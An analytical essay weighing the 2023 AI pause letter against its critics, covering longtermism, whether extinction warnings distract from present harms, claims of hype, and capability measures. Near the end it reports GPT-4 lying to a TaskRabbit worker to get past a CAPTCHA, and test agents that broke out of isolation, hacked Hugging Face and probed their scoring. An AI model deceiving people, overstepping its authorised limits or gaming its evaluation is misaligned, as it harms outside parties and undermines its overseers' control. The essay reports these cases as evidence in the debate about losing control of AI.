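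A large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warn about. Many worried that developers didn't understand their own systems, and the other dangers they described were similar to those in the counter-statement: misinformation, lost jobs, emotional attachment to chatbots and the power of a few companies. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol who signed the letter, shared two of the objectors' main complaints. He was angry about the treatment of outsourced content moderators and thought it absurd to develop ever more complex AI in the middle of a climate emergency.

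Others did fear extinction. James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it has even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity. That argument applies equally well for someone who cares only about people alive today. None of the motives that Struckman and Kupiec report depends on how many people might live in the far future.

These findings warrant caution. About three-quarters of the emails produced no contribution, and 37 people are a tiny fraction of the tens of thousands who signed. The students did the work for a course, without peer review, and acknowledge "unabashed sampling bias". They also let interviewees approve how the paper represented them. Critics had been attacking the letter for weeks before the interviews, so signatories had some reason to stress their most moderate-sounding views. One of the people quoted, the former Microsoft executive Yu-Ting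 Kuo, hadn't signed the letter.

The charge of longtermism has a further problem because nobody asked respondents about it. The longer questionnaire has 20 questions, including whether AGI is likely within a lifetime and whether misaligned AI is a greater worry than malicious use, but none about future generations, so the answers can't show whether a respondent was a longtermist.

The study also can't show why FLI wrote the letter, because apart from the few experts FLI's staff had consulted, the signatories knew nothing about it until FLI asked them to sign. Struckman and Kupiec point out that Tegmark and his institute did believe AI posed an existential risk. But the interviews undermine the assumption that people who signed must have shared FLI's outlook. The researchers who wrote the counter-statement were "dismayed" that so many computing professionals had signed a longtermist organization's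 letter, but at least some of those professionals had signed for reasons much like the researchers' own.

### The eugenics footnote

The letter's fifth note was unexpected evidence for the critics. Near the end of the letter, the drafters write that society "has hit pause on other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects on society". In the note, the Future of Life Institute lists human cloning, human germline modification, gain-of-function research and eugenics as examples. Germline modification means changing genes that children will inherit, and gain-of-function research can involve making a virus more dangerous to study it.

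In a note, the counter-statement calls eugenics "a very real and harmful practice" that began in the nineteenth century and continues today, and objects that the letter treats it as only "potentially catastrophic".

The objectors were right about the wording. Governments in the United States, Germany and elsewhere sterilized people by force under eugenic laws, so the catastrophe was more than potential. "Hit pause" is also a poor description, because it suggests that society stopped in time and might one day resume. The drafters probably had the other three examples in mind when they described the catastrophe as potential, then added a fourth that didn't fit. People familiar with the history of eugenics would have been less likely to make that mistake, which somewhat supports the objectors' complaint about whom FLI had consulted.

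But the note is poor evidence of sympathy for eugenics, since the drafters list eugenics among the things society was right to stop. The note even counts against the wider charge. If FLI wanted us to become "radically enhanced posthumans", it would be odd for it to cite germline modification as a dangerous technology that society had sensibly paused. Altering inherited genes is one of the most direct ways to enhance human beings, and Gebru and Torres associate genetic engineering with the second wave of eugenics.

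FLI's FAQs cited a much better precedent, the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genetic material from different organisms. Scientists had paused some experiments because they might be hazardous. They ended the pause at the conference, where they banned certain kinds of work and drew up rules that let the rest go ahead.

### Does it matter where an idea comes from?

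Gellers thought the whole argument about longtermism was *ad hominem*, an attempt to discredit a proposal by discrediting the people behind it. He found criticism of longtermism sensible in itself, including the warnings about eugenics, but called its use against the letter guilt by association. He was right about the logic, because whether a laboratory can control its next model depends on facts about the model, regardless of what Bostrom has written.

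Gellers then weakened his own case by attributing the critics' hostility to a wish for credit. This too was an argument about motives, and he had less evidence for it than the critics had for theirs. He also claimed that they fully supported the letter's aims, though they took no position on the pause in their counter-statement.

The critics can answer that they linked the letter to longtermism to question its priorities, not to refute its predictions. No government can deal with every danger at once, so somebody has to choose which come first, and it is reasonable to ask why certain people chose as they did. The philosopher Alice Crary makes a version of this argument in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*. She thinks that longtermism owes its wealth and influence to its fit with existing economic arrangements, not to the quality of its moral ideas, and that it doesn't examine how those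 arrangements helped to create the dangers it warns about. Rich donors may well prefer funding research on a future superintelligence to funding a campaign for higher pay in their own industry.

Longtermism is a plausible explanation for the letter's priorities, but it is hard to separate from a simpler one. FLI had worked on large-scale risks since 2014, and organizations tend to write about their specialty. Either explanation would account for why the drafters didn't mention data labelers. Longtermism fits less well with FLI's detailed proposals on discrimination and consumer deception in April 2023, which a strict longtermist would have had little reason to include.

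If the objectors judged ideas by their origins alone, they would also have to fault Dori-Hacohen's cited paper, which borrows its central concept from Ord, one of the best-known longtermists. Borrowing the concept doesn't make the paper's argument any worse.

Whether the argument comes from longtermism matters more when the estimated risk is smaller. If the chance that AI will kill everyone is one in 100 million, the risk outranks hunger or disease only if we count an enormous number of future people, and it is fair to ask who came up with that number and whom it suits. If the chance is 1% or more, the lives of people already born are reason enough to worry, and the argument has to be about whether the estimate is right.

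## Do warnings of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

The critics also objected that talk of existential risk takes attention, money or regulation away from present harms. This distraction claim applies whatever moral theory lies behind the warnings. Someone who fears for people already born and estimates the risk honestly can still do damage if the warning pushes aside problems that governments could tackle today. The claim is causal, so it is true only if present harms would get more attention, money or regulation if people talked less about extinction.

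In a June 2023 editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", *Nature* claimed that warnings of extinction draw attention away from present harms. It compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand and said that the image of an all-powerful machine "works to the advantage of tech firms", because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The philosopher Huw Price quotes the editorial to attack it in *Big bang, low bar* (2024).

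Two months later, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, published *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* in Scientific American. In the version printed in February 2024, they write that company laboratories publish reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios", and that people who fear a rogue AI then cite those reports as science. Their examples are *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* and OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, both of which the pause letter had cited. They say that nobody can check OpenAI's claims because the company won't describe its training data. As evidence of the effect on government, they point to the summer of 2023, when AI executives met President Biden and made voluntary commitments that Bender and Hanna call "toothless".

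Critics still argue that warnings of extinction draw attention away from present harms. In May 2026, Bender told the BBC that AI companies' alarms belong to a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). According to Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, Gebru told CNN that talk of future autonomous machines and rivalry between states leaves algorithmic discrimination and the concentration of power in the background.

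The usual reply is that people can worry about two things. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, made it in Time two days before Hanna and Bender's article came out. They are obviously right that it's possible, but the critics were talking about what happens in practice. There are at least four things that might happen:

- the public hears less about present harms, or cares less about them;
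- funders give less money to research on them;
- lawmakers work on speculative dangers and neglect existing ones;
- people blame a rogue machine and let off the company that built it.

These effects are largely independent. Voters could stay just as worried about biased software while a ministry quietly moved its budget elsewhere.

### Two fields and one pool

In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) points out that if the two fields share a fixed pool of attention, any attention AI safety gains must come from AI ethics. But he adds that a surge of interest in AI safety may persuade people that the whole subject matters, so that total attention grows and some of the new attention goes to AI ethics. Häggström has worked a little in both fields but says that his heart is mostly in AI safety.

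In an example with invented numbers, newspapers print 100 articles a month about the dangers of AI, 20 about extinction and 80 about present harms. Then extinction becomes a big story and gets 50 articles.

| | Extinction | Present harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| The total stays fixed | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| The total grows a little | 50 | 65 | 115 |
| The total grows a lot | 50 | 110 | 160 |

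The change in the number of articles on present harms (B) equals the change in the total (C) minus the change in articles on extinction (A). Articles on extinction rose by 30, so articles on present harms increase only if the total rises by more than 30. In the third row, the total rises by only 15, so articles on present harms fall by 15.

In the last row, coverage of present harms rises from 80 articles to 110, but its share falls from 80% to 69%. People who accept these figures could still disagree about whether present harms have lost attention, because some care about the number of articles and others about which danger dominates the news.

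Comparing coverage before and after the letter can also mislead, because ChatGPT had come out a few months earlier and interest in everything to do with AI was rising anyway. If the number of articles on present harms rose from 80 to 110, but would have reached 130 without the extinction stories, then those stories reduced coverage of present harms by 20 articles despite the overall rise. Nobody can observe what coverage would have been without them, so researchers have to estimate it or recreate the comparison on a small scale in an experiment.

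Whether warnings of extinction compete with present harms probably depends on the resource being shared. A website can add articles almost without limit, but a parliamentary committee has limited time, and a research agency has to divide this year's budget regardless of press coverage. Häggström concludes that whether the warnings increase or reduce attention to present harms is an empirical question, and he considered it still open in 2024.

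### Experiments on readers

One of the two early studies Häggström cites is a 2023 experiment that D. Friedrich ran as a project for a course on AI safety. He asked 82 people about their attitudes to AI safety and to biased AI, and varied which subject came first. The respondents were students, according to the abstract on the site of BlueDot, which trains people to work on AI safety. If worry about one danger drives out worry about the other, the students asked about AI safety first should have cared less about bias.

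Their concern about bias was no lower on any of Friedrich's measures, which covered how important the problem was and whether it deserved new policies and research money. They supported policies against bias somewhat more, though this may be chance, since it was only one of several measures. Students who worried more about one problem also tended to worry more about the other, but the correlation was weak (0.28). With only 82 students, Friedrich could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction.

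Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran a much larger test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 people in all: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

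Hoes and Gilardi had one group of participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT rewrote them all in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

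People who read the extinction headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If extinction warnings distract from present harms, the same headlines should also lower the ratings for immediate harms. The table gives the changes in those ratings, with a dash where the article has no result.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
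|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of the seven numbers is negative. In the second study, readers of the extinction headlines thought that immediate harms would matter less if they happened. Researchers who test many hypotheses will get some striking results by chance, so Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The corrected P value was 0.051, just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The effect did not appear in the third study, which was larger and had participants rate every statement instead of one chosen at random.

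The negative result therefore deserves a mention but not much weight. Most of the positive results are weak too. After the correction, only the +0.18 from the first study is clearly different from zero, and the question behind it was muddled because it combined whether AI would cause a harm with whether it could. The results suggest that a few extinction headlines don't make people care less about bias or lost jobs, and may not make them care more either.

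The participants also rated AI as much more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and rated the immediate harms as much more likely, even when they had just read about the end of humanity. If governments neglect present harms, it is probably not because the public has forgotten about them.

### What a survey can't tell us about the news

Hoes and Gilardi gave their participants the headlines, but editors normally choose which stories readers see, and the critics are at least as worried about that choice. An editor with room for one story about AI may run the extinction warning and drop a story about a wrongful arrest. The control group read no headlines, so a comparison with it shows whether an extinction story lowers concern about present harms, but not what readers lose when that story replaces one about a present harm. A comparison with the group that read about immediate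 harms would come closer to measuring that loss, but it wouldn't show how often editors make the swap.

Ratings are also limited because they don't force a choice. A participant can give every danger nine out of ten, but a minister who schedules one bill has to leave another out. Survey participants have also agreed to read what they are given, whereas distraction often means that someone never opens the other article. And reading five headlines is much less exposure than three years of news. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes put the finding more cautiously than her article's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

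The critics' own evidence about news coverage consists mostly of impressions. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* describes the coverage in September 2026, after a young researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". On the BBC's Newsnight, Geoffrey Hinton, who had won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called a risk of extinction above 10% within a decade "not unreasonable", and the presenter's only reply was "Wow". The essay quotes Bender, who objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". In her view, journalists treat people in the industry as the experts and put everyone else in the "sceptics box".

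That is a plausible account of how attention could shift without any change in public opinion, and someone could test it by counting guests and articles. But the same news story produced an example of Häggström's spillover. In NPR's *Could AI kill us all?* (2026), the presenter asked Thomas Dekeyser, who has written a history of people refusing machines, about Coxon's warning. He said there was some danger in talking about speculative risks instead of what AI was already doing. When she asked about the current harms, he told a national audience about data centers that leave people with higher bills or without clean water. He probably wouldn't have been on the program that day without the extinction story.

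Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy groups that want the public involved in AI governance, tested messages on 1,063 people and found extinction the weakest theme for getting them to act. Jobs, relationships and mental health worked better. This could reassure the critics, since warnings that move few people can't easily draw them away from other causes. But it could also make their complaint more serious, if extinction fills the news without making the public more willing to demand anything. The test wasn't designed to distinguish between these possibilities.

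### Searches and grants

The other early study that Häggström cites is by Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and places himself nearer to the AI safety camp. At the end of 2023, Grunewald collected real-world signs of what had happened to AI ethics since the spring. Häggström thinks they point quite clearly to a substantial net increase in attention and resources for the field.

Grunewald began with Google searches since January 2022. General interest in AI could push up searches for everything, so he treated it as a common cause in his statistical model when estimating the effect of interest in extinction. For most topics, he couldn't distinguish that effect from zero. More searches about existential risk went with more searches for Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, but with fewer searches for "copyright" and slightly fewer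 for "AI ethics".

Those two exceptions look like the trap in the invented example. Searches for both terms were well above their level in the months just after ChatGPT's release, but by the model's estimate, they might have risen further without the talk of extinction. The evidence is weak either way, because most searches for "copyright" have nothing to do with AI, and the model works only if no other hidden cause, such as a big lawsuit, affected both kinds of search. Grunewald himself says there probably were such causes.

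He also found that prominent critics were gaining Twitter followers at least as fast as before. Bender's count jumped around the time extinction was in the news. But people may follow a critic because they enjoy the argument, which does little to help workers such as data labelers in Nairobi.

The grants are better evidence because they pay for research. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, which raised the yearly amount from about $330,000 to $550,000. Its support for the Algorithmic Justice League rose from $570,000 over five years to $1.33 million over three. In November 2023, ten American foundations said they would give more than $200 million to work on present harms, though they didn't say by when.

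DAIR's funding looks less encouraging if one includes the MacArthur Foundation, which gave it $1 million over two years in 2021. Grunewald lists no new MacArthur grant to DAIR in 2023, although the foundation supported two similar groups that year. This gap can have many causes, but it shows how much the result depends on which grants one counts. Foundations also often take months to decide, so a change in priorities in the spring of 2023 might not have appeared in their grants until later. Gebru told The Markup that researchers who uncover harms are "extremely under-resourced", which can be true even while their grants are rising.

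Private money may be a poor place to look for crowding out. FLI's money could have come at DAIR's expense only if a donor like Vitalik Buterin had considered giving his cryptocurrency to DAIR instead. Public money is different because many kinds of researchers apply for the same funds. For example, FLI asked for at least a quarter of any new national AI laboratory's resources to go to technical safety, and AI ethics researchers might also want to use those resources. A study of government research budgets over several years would be a much better test than the grants of two foundations.

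### Laws and summits

Months of headlines about extinction did not keep present harms out of President Biden's executive order on AI, signed at the end of October 2023. The order covered bias, fraud, privacy and the loss of jobs, among other things. Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned that same month that talk of hypothetical dangers diverts resources and legislative attention, but she called the order "quite comprehensive".

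The AI Safety Summit that Britain held a few days later fits the distraction claim better. Three of its four roundtables on risk were on subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights, fairness and equality together. The organizers said that national governments and existing international processes could best handle the other harms. This reasoning has some merit, since a country can outlaw a discriminatory hiring program by itself but can't do much alone about a danger that crosses borders. Still, a two-day summit has a fixed amount of ministers' time and press attention to divide among the risks.

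Politicians have also heard the critics. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, an article on global AI policy, reports that a House of Lords committee thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. Those problems included cyberattacks, terrorist content and child sexual abuse material. Most of these are security problems, so a politician could accept the committee's advice and still ignore the border systems and labeling contracts that the counter-statement was about.

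Corporate lobbying is a rival explanation for weak rules in the European Union, and it doesn't depend on anyone believing in a rogue superintelligence. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* cites a Corporate Europe Observatory finding that two-thirds of European Parliament members' meetings on AI in 2023 were with companies and trade associations. Meta sent policymakers a 134-page document with suggestions for rewriting the AI Act. By Transformer's account, the French company Mistral nearly blocked the law, helped by its close ties to President Macron.

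Nature's editors might answer that the two explanations are compatible, because companies can use extinction stories to lobby. That would be more convincing with an example of a company winning a weaker rule on discrimination or labor by pointing to extinction. The voluntary commitments that Hanna and Bender cite come closest, but they don't show that Biden would have secured binding rules if the executives had talked about something else. Biden also later issued an executive order that took up many of the critics' concerns.

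Friedrich thought that the warnings could even have the opposite effect. A group of European lawmakers answered the pause letter with their own letter, which was skeptical about extinction, and he suggested that this may have sped up the AI Act, though he offered no proof. To settle either account, one would need to learn why officials acted as they did, from successive drafts of a law or from interviews with the people who wrote it. One can't learn this from a survey of the public or from a list of the subjects a finished law covers, since a law may cover discrimination while the government spends the enforcement money on something else.

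### Who gets the blame

The four researchers had already raised the fourth possibility, that people blame the machine instead of its builders, in their counter-statement. Gebru told The Markup that calling language models intelligent lets companies "relinquish their responsibility to build safe systems". Dekeyser applied the idea to AI agents that escape their makers' control. He told NPR that a company produced the agent and the conditions in which it could go rogue, yet people tell a story about the rogue AI.

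Warnings of extinction could lead people to blame AI instead of the companies behind it, even if they stay interested in present harms. A reader could follow every story about biased software and still blame the software. The Zurich experiments don't settle this objection, because Hoes and Gilardi didn't measure whom people would blame. Their 19 outcomes included people's feelings toward AI and how powerful they thought it was. An experiment on blame could describe the same accident in two ways, once with an AI that escaped and once with a company that failed to contain it, and then ask who should pay the victims.

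Dekeyser chose an odd target, though. Coxon's statement was about as direct an attack on the companies as a former employee could make, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI by name of racing toward superintelligence. The pause letter's drafters had also criticized the laboratories, so warnings of extinction can evidently put the blame on people. Whether readers remember the company or the model may depend more on the wording than on the subject, since a story about extinction could say either "the model escaped" or "the company let its model escape."

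### If there is some distraction, is it a mistake?

Price's attack on Nature challenges the critics' assumption that it would be bad if extinction warnings drew attention away from present harms. His title refers to the safety rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we take it seriously. He illustrates it with the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers warned that cold weather could make its seals fail, managers overruled them, and seven people died. In criminal trials we accept some wrong acquittals to avoid convicting the innocent. But when a danger threatens everyone alive, Price argues, wrongly dismissing it is the worse mistake, so the burden of proof falls on those who want to set it aside.

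Price uses commercial flying as a rough guide to how safe we should want to be. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, there is roughly one accident for every 10 million flights. He thinks we should worry about a threat to the species until it is no likelier than that. One objection is that anybody could then hold up any project by imagining a big enough disaster. Price accepts that this is a reasonable worry in general but replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny.

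This is a good answer to the headline "stop talking", but it doesn't help much with setting a budget. We can follow a rule to take a danger seriously and still not know how many researchers or hours of parliamentary time it should get, or whether the next million dollars would do more good there than in protecting people from software that gets them wrongly arrested. Price accepts that money and time are limited. He wants one community to look at both kinds of risk together, which he thinks would waste less than splitting them up.

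Meredith Whittaker, one of the best-known critics, has called the existential danger a "ghost story". Häggström argues that if she is right, any time regulators spend on it is wasted, even if present harms get no less attention as a result, but if she is wrong, diverting some effort may be exactly what is needed. Grunewald came to much the same view after reviewing his evidence on searches and grants.

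## Was the powerful AI the letter feared imaginary?

Whittaker dismissed the danger as a "ghost story". The objectors mostly called it "hype", a word that covered four separate claims:

- language models do not understand language;
- nobody has built a digital mind;
- AI systems were not becoming human-competitive at general tasks;
- losing control of AI systems is not a real prospect.

Someone can accept any of these claims and reject the others. A chess program beats every living player, though hardly anyone thinks it has a mind. Bender and Inie (2026) come close to saying this themselves in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, where they write that even a flawless performance of a task we associate with intelligence does not make a system intelligent. If so, a system that lacks intelligence in their sense might still perform the task flawlessly, and a government worried about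 what AI can do would have no reason to worry less.

The phrase "stochastic parrot" has caused the same confusion. In *Here's An Example Of How To Make A Debate Less Stupid*, the journalist Jesse Singal describes how the researcher David Manheim grew tired of people repeating the phrase without specifying an argument, and wrote a paper to separate the possible arguments and identify the valid ones.

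### Can a program learn meaning from text alone?

The claim about understanding is the most carefully argued. Bender and Koller (2020) published the argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), three months before Bender and her co-authors submitted the parrots paper. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate, Bender and Koller's paper grew out of a long Twitter argument in 2018 and won a prize at the field's main conference.

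Bender and Koller define form as whatever we can observe of language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. They write meaning as M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is what a speaker intends to communicate with it. To understand someone is to work back from e to i. A dictionary isn't enough for this. When a photographer asks a sitter to "do a Napoleon", the sitter has to guess that she wants a hand inside the coat.

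A language model trained only to predict text is given many examples of linguistic expressions but none of the intents they were used to communicate. Bender and Koller conclude that it can't learn the relation between the two, however much text it gets.

They illustrate this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at spotting patterns and learns to predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

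The octopus handles small talk easily. When A describes a catapult she has made from coconuts, it replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say that in reply to similar messages. A is satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Then, chased by a bear, she asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks, and the octopus, which has never come across a stick or a bear, can't help. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, A's question as a prompt, and it produced "You're not going to get away with this!"

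They add evidence from children, who don't seem to learn a language from form alone either. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not pick up German. Babies learn words best when they and an adult are paying attention to the same thing and both know it. Three years later, in the lecture *ChatGP-why*, Bender (2023) asked her audience to imagine having unlimited time in the National Library of Thailand, with all pictures and non-Thai text removed. She argued that a visitor could learn Thai there only by using outside knowledge, for instance by recognizing a translation of a book she already knew.

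The main reply is that text contains a lot of information about the world. What people write about ropes and bears depends partly on how ropes and bears behave. So a program predicting the next line of a message about an unfamiliar device may do best by working out how such devices behave. Bender and Koller answer that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many replies. But it's possible to handle infinitely many cases without memorizing them. For example, a child who has learned to add can add two numbers she has never seen together.

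Even if this reply is right, the octopus has had no contact with coconuts. It might learn that they are round, float and grow on palms, and still be unable to pick one out of a pile of objects. Whether it understands the word "coconut" depends partly on how much contact with the world we think understanding requires. Most of us know Napoleon only through words and pictures, though we learned many of those words among real people and objects.

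Bender and Koller also explain how their conclusion could hold even if a model succeeded. They discuss programs that learn to translate between two languages from separate texts in each, without any paired sentences. They write that if these programs became as accurate as those trained on pairs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they suggest that accurate translation might not require understanding. This is consistent, but it makes "does not understand" a poor guide to what a system will be able to do.

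Bender and Koller did make one prediction, that a system trained only on form would fail a sensitive enough test. Their example was the question about the bear, and chatbots now answer that sort of question sensibly. This doesn't refute the theory, because those chatbots have learned from more than form. GPT-4 could take images as input, and people had rated its answers during training. Bender and Koller accept that a system might learn some meaning from photographs matched with text, or from other data that links words to something else.

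Bender and Koller's concession about programming languages matters most for current AI. They had argued that a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, could not learn what the programs do. Colleagues pointed out that the code includes unit tests, which specify what a program should produce from a given input. Bender and Koller agreed that a system built to interpret these tests could conceivably learn the meaning of Java. AI companies now train coding systems by having them run programs and checking the results, which gives the systems much more of this kind of evidence. The 2020 argument was about models like BERT and GPT-2, and it needs at least some revision before anyone applies it to today's coding systems.

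Bender has not publicly narrowed her conclusion. In El País's *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), she says language models only manipulate form.

### Has anyone built a digital mind?

In her 2023 lecture, Bender pointed out that "neural nets" aren't artificial brains, despite the name. Their units are mathematical functions loosely modeled on what scientists in the 1940s thought about neurons. In El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), she blames companies for encouraging the illusion of a mind by having chatbots call themselves "I" and displaying dots, as if someone were typing, while the program prepares a reply.

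These are good reasons not to trust the impression a chatbot makes, but they are weaker as proof that it has no mind. Simple parts can form a system with abilities that none of them has, just as neurons that don't individually understand English form a brain that does. Researchers have no agreed test for a mind in a machine, so nothing AI systems have done since 2023 can settle the matter, and Bender's denial is about as well supported now as it was then.

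The Future of Life Institute never offered much evidence of minds in AI systems. Its FAQs define AGI by performance, as systems "competitive with humanity's best at almost any task", and a system could meet that definition without any inner life. Bender and Inie revive a useful test for language that attributes minds to machines. The computer scientist Drew McDermott wrote in 1976 that a programmer who had named part of a program "UNDERSTAND" should rename it "G0034" and see whether he could still convince anyone that it understood something. The drafters warned that laboratories were racing to build ever more powerful "digital minds" that nobody could predict or reliably control. Replacing "digital minds" with "G0034s" would make the sentence sound absurd, but the warning would be the same, because the phrase added only some drama.

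### What was the evidence in March 2023?

People can test whether a system competes with humans at a task, whatever their views about minds. The letter's drafters cited two documents to show that AI systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks".

Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, wrote *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* after trying out an early version of GPT-4. They gave it problems in mathematics, programming, medicine, law and psychology, and made up many of them so that the model could not simply have memorized the answers. When they asked it to draw a unicorn by writing code for a diagram, it produced a crude but recognizable one. They concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early, incomplete AGI, but admitted that their approach was subjective and informal.

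OpenAI's technical report relied more on exams. GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, the test for American lawyers, while its predecessor had scored around the bottom 10%.

In her thread, Bender ridiculed *Sparks* as speculative fiction and the technical report as advertising copy. The first charge was unfair to Bubeck and his colleagues, who published many of their prompts and GPT-4's answers for readers to judge. But she and Hanna also made a serious complaint, that nobody could check OpenAI's claims. An outsider who doesn't know what a model was trained on can't rule out that the exam questions were included. A program's score on an exam designed for people may also be less informative than a person's, since a person who passes the bar exam can usually do many things the exam doesn't test.

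Test scores had recently misled researchers about what a language model could do. Bender and Koller recount that BERT did surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments until two researchers, Niven and Kao, added copies of the questions with one part negated. Its score then fell to chance, because it had been relying on individual words that happened to appear with the right answers. It was reasonable to wonder whether GPT-4's results had a similar explanation.

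The dispute continued after the letter. The Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* describes a public debate the museum held between Bender and Bubeck on whether chatbots really understand. Bubeck had by then left Microsoft for OpenAI.

The Future of Life Institute answered the charge of hype in its FAQs. Its staff wrote that many leading scientists thought AGI was achievable, that several laboratories had made it their goal, and that no natural law or technical barrier ruled it out. They would therefore assume that AGI was possible and might come "sooner than many expected". They acknowledged that they might be wrong, but thought the consequences would be profound if they were right.

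This reply supports taking precautions, but it doesn't show that AGI was near. Something can be physically possible and still be centuries away, and a company's goal is weak evidence that the company will reach it. The staff made a stronger argument when they said that AI systems were becoming more powerful and that nobody knew the upper limit.

FLI also cited an incident from OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4. During a test, the model told a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, that it was a person with poor eyesight, and got him to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The deception was striking, although the testers had set up the situation and helped the model along. FLI didn't mention that, according to the same report, GPT-4 was ineffective at copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown on its own. In March 2023, the argument that people could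 lose control of AI rested mostly on where the technology was going.

### How far have the systems come since?

The best-known measure of that direction comes from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do by themselves. Its staff find out how long skilled people take over a set of tasks, mostly in software, then have AI systems attempt the same tasks. Systems usually fail more often as the tasks get longer for people, and METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success is

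1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

where t is the time a skilled person needs, β sets how steeply success falls, and h is the system's "50% time horizon". When t equals h, the chance is one half. Suppose that h is an hour and β is 1. The system would then succeed at 80% of the tasks that take a person 15 minutes, but only 20% of those that take four hours.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts GPT-4's time horizon at 3.5 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, more than 270 times as long. That is at least eight doublings in the three years between GPT-4's release and METR's test of the newer model, or about one every four and a half months.

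The measure has large gaps. A system with a 16-hour horizon still fails half of the tasks of that length, so it can't be relied on to work alone for two days. The hours measure how long people need, and a system may finish much sooner. The tasks also have clear goals and results that a computer can usually check, unlike much of what people do at work. METR itself calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its set contains too few tasks that long. In March 2026 it also corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, a small change compared with the 270-fold increase.

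The figures partly support both sides of the 2023 dispute. At 3.5 minutes, GPT-4 was a poor rival for a professional programmer, so Bender had reason to mock the idea that it was already human-competitive, which FLI's FAQs claimed. But the drafters wrote "becoming" in the letter, and they were right about the direction in software. Anyone who took the charge of hype to mean that the systems would barely improve was badly misled. The objectors never gave a forecast that METR could test, though Bender and Inie still write in 2026 that human-like language oversells systems that are "likely to under-deliver".

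Whether AI is human-competitive at *general* tasks is less clear. A good score on programming tasks doesn't show that a system can run a clinic or settle a quarrel between colleagues, and METR's tasks weren't designed to test that.

The objectors could have accepted that AI was becoming more capable and kept most of their case. Bender argued in her 2023 lecture, as the DeepMind survey had, that a chatbot may become more dangerous as its answers become more accurate. More capable systems can also displace more artists and make their owners richer. Most of the counter-statement would need no change if it had granted that GPT-4's successors would be powerful.

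### Is loss of control a real prospect?

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, Mitchell's employer when she signed the counter-statement. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, METR's August 2026 report on the attack, found that agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged messages, and that hundreds had joined in. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

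These agents pursued a goal related to their task by means their operators had not authorized, and they harmed a company that had no part in the test. That is a problem whether or not the agents have understanding or a mind. Their behavior is strong evidence against the claim that loss of control belongs only in science fiction, at least if "control" means that a company can keep its systems within the limits it sets.

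The attack also weakens Bender's argument that companies could control their systems by not releasing them. These agents did their damage during an internal test, so keeping them from the public would not have protected Hugging Face. OpenAI could have declined to run the test or to build the agents, but extending Bender's remedy that far brings it much closer to the pause.

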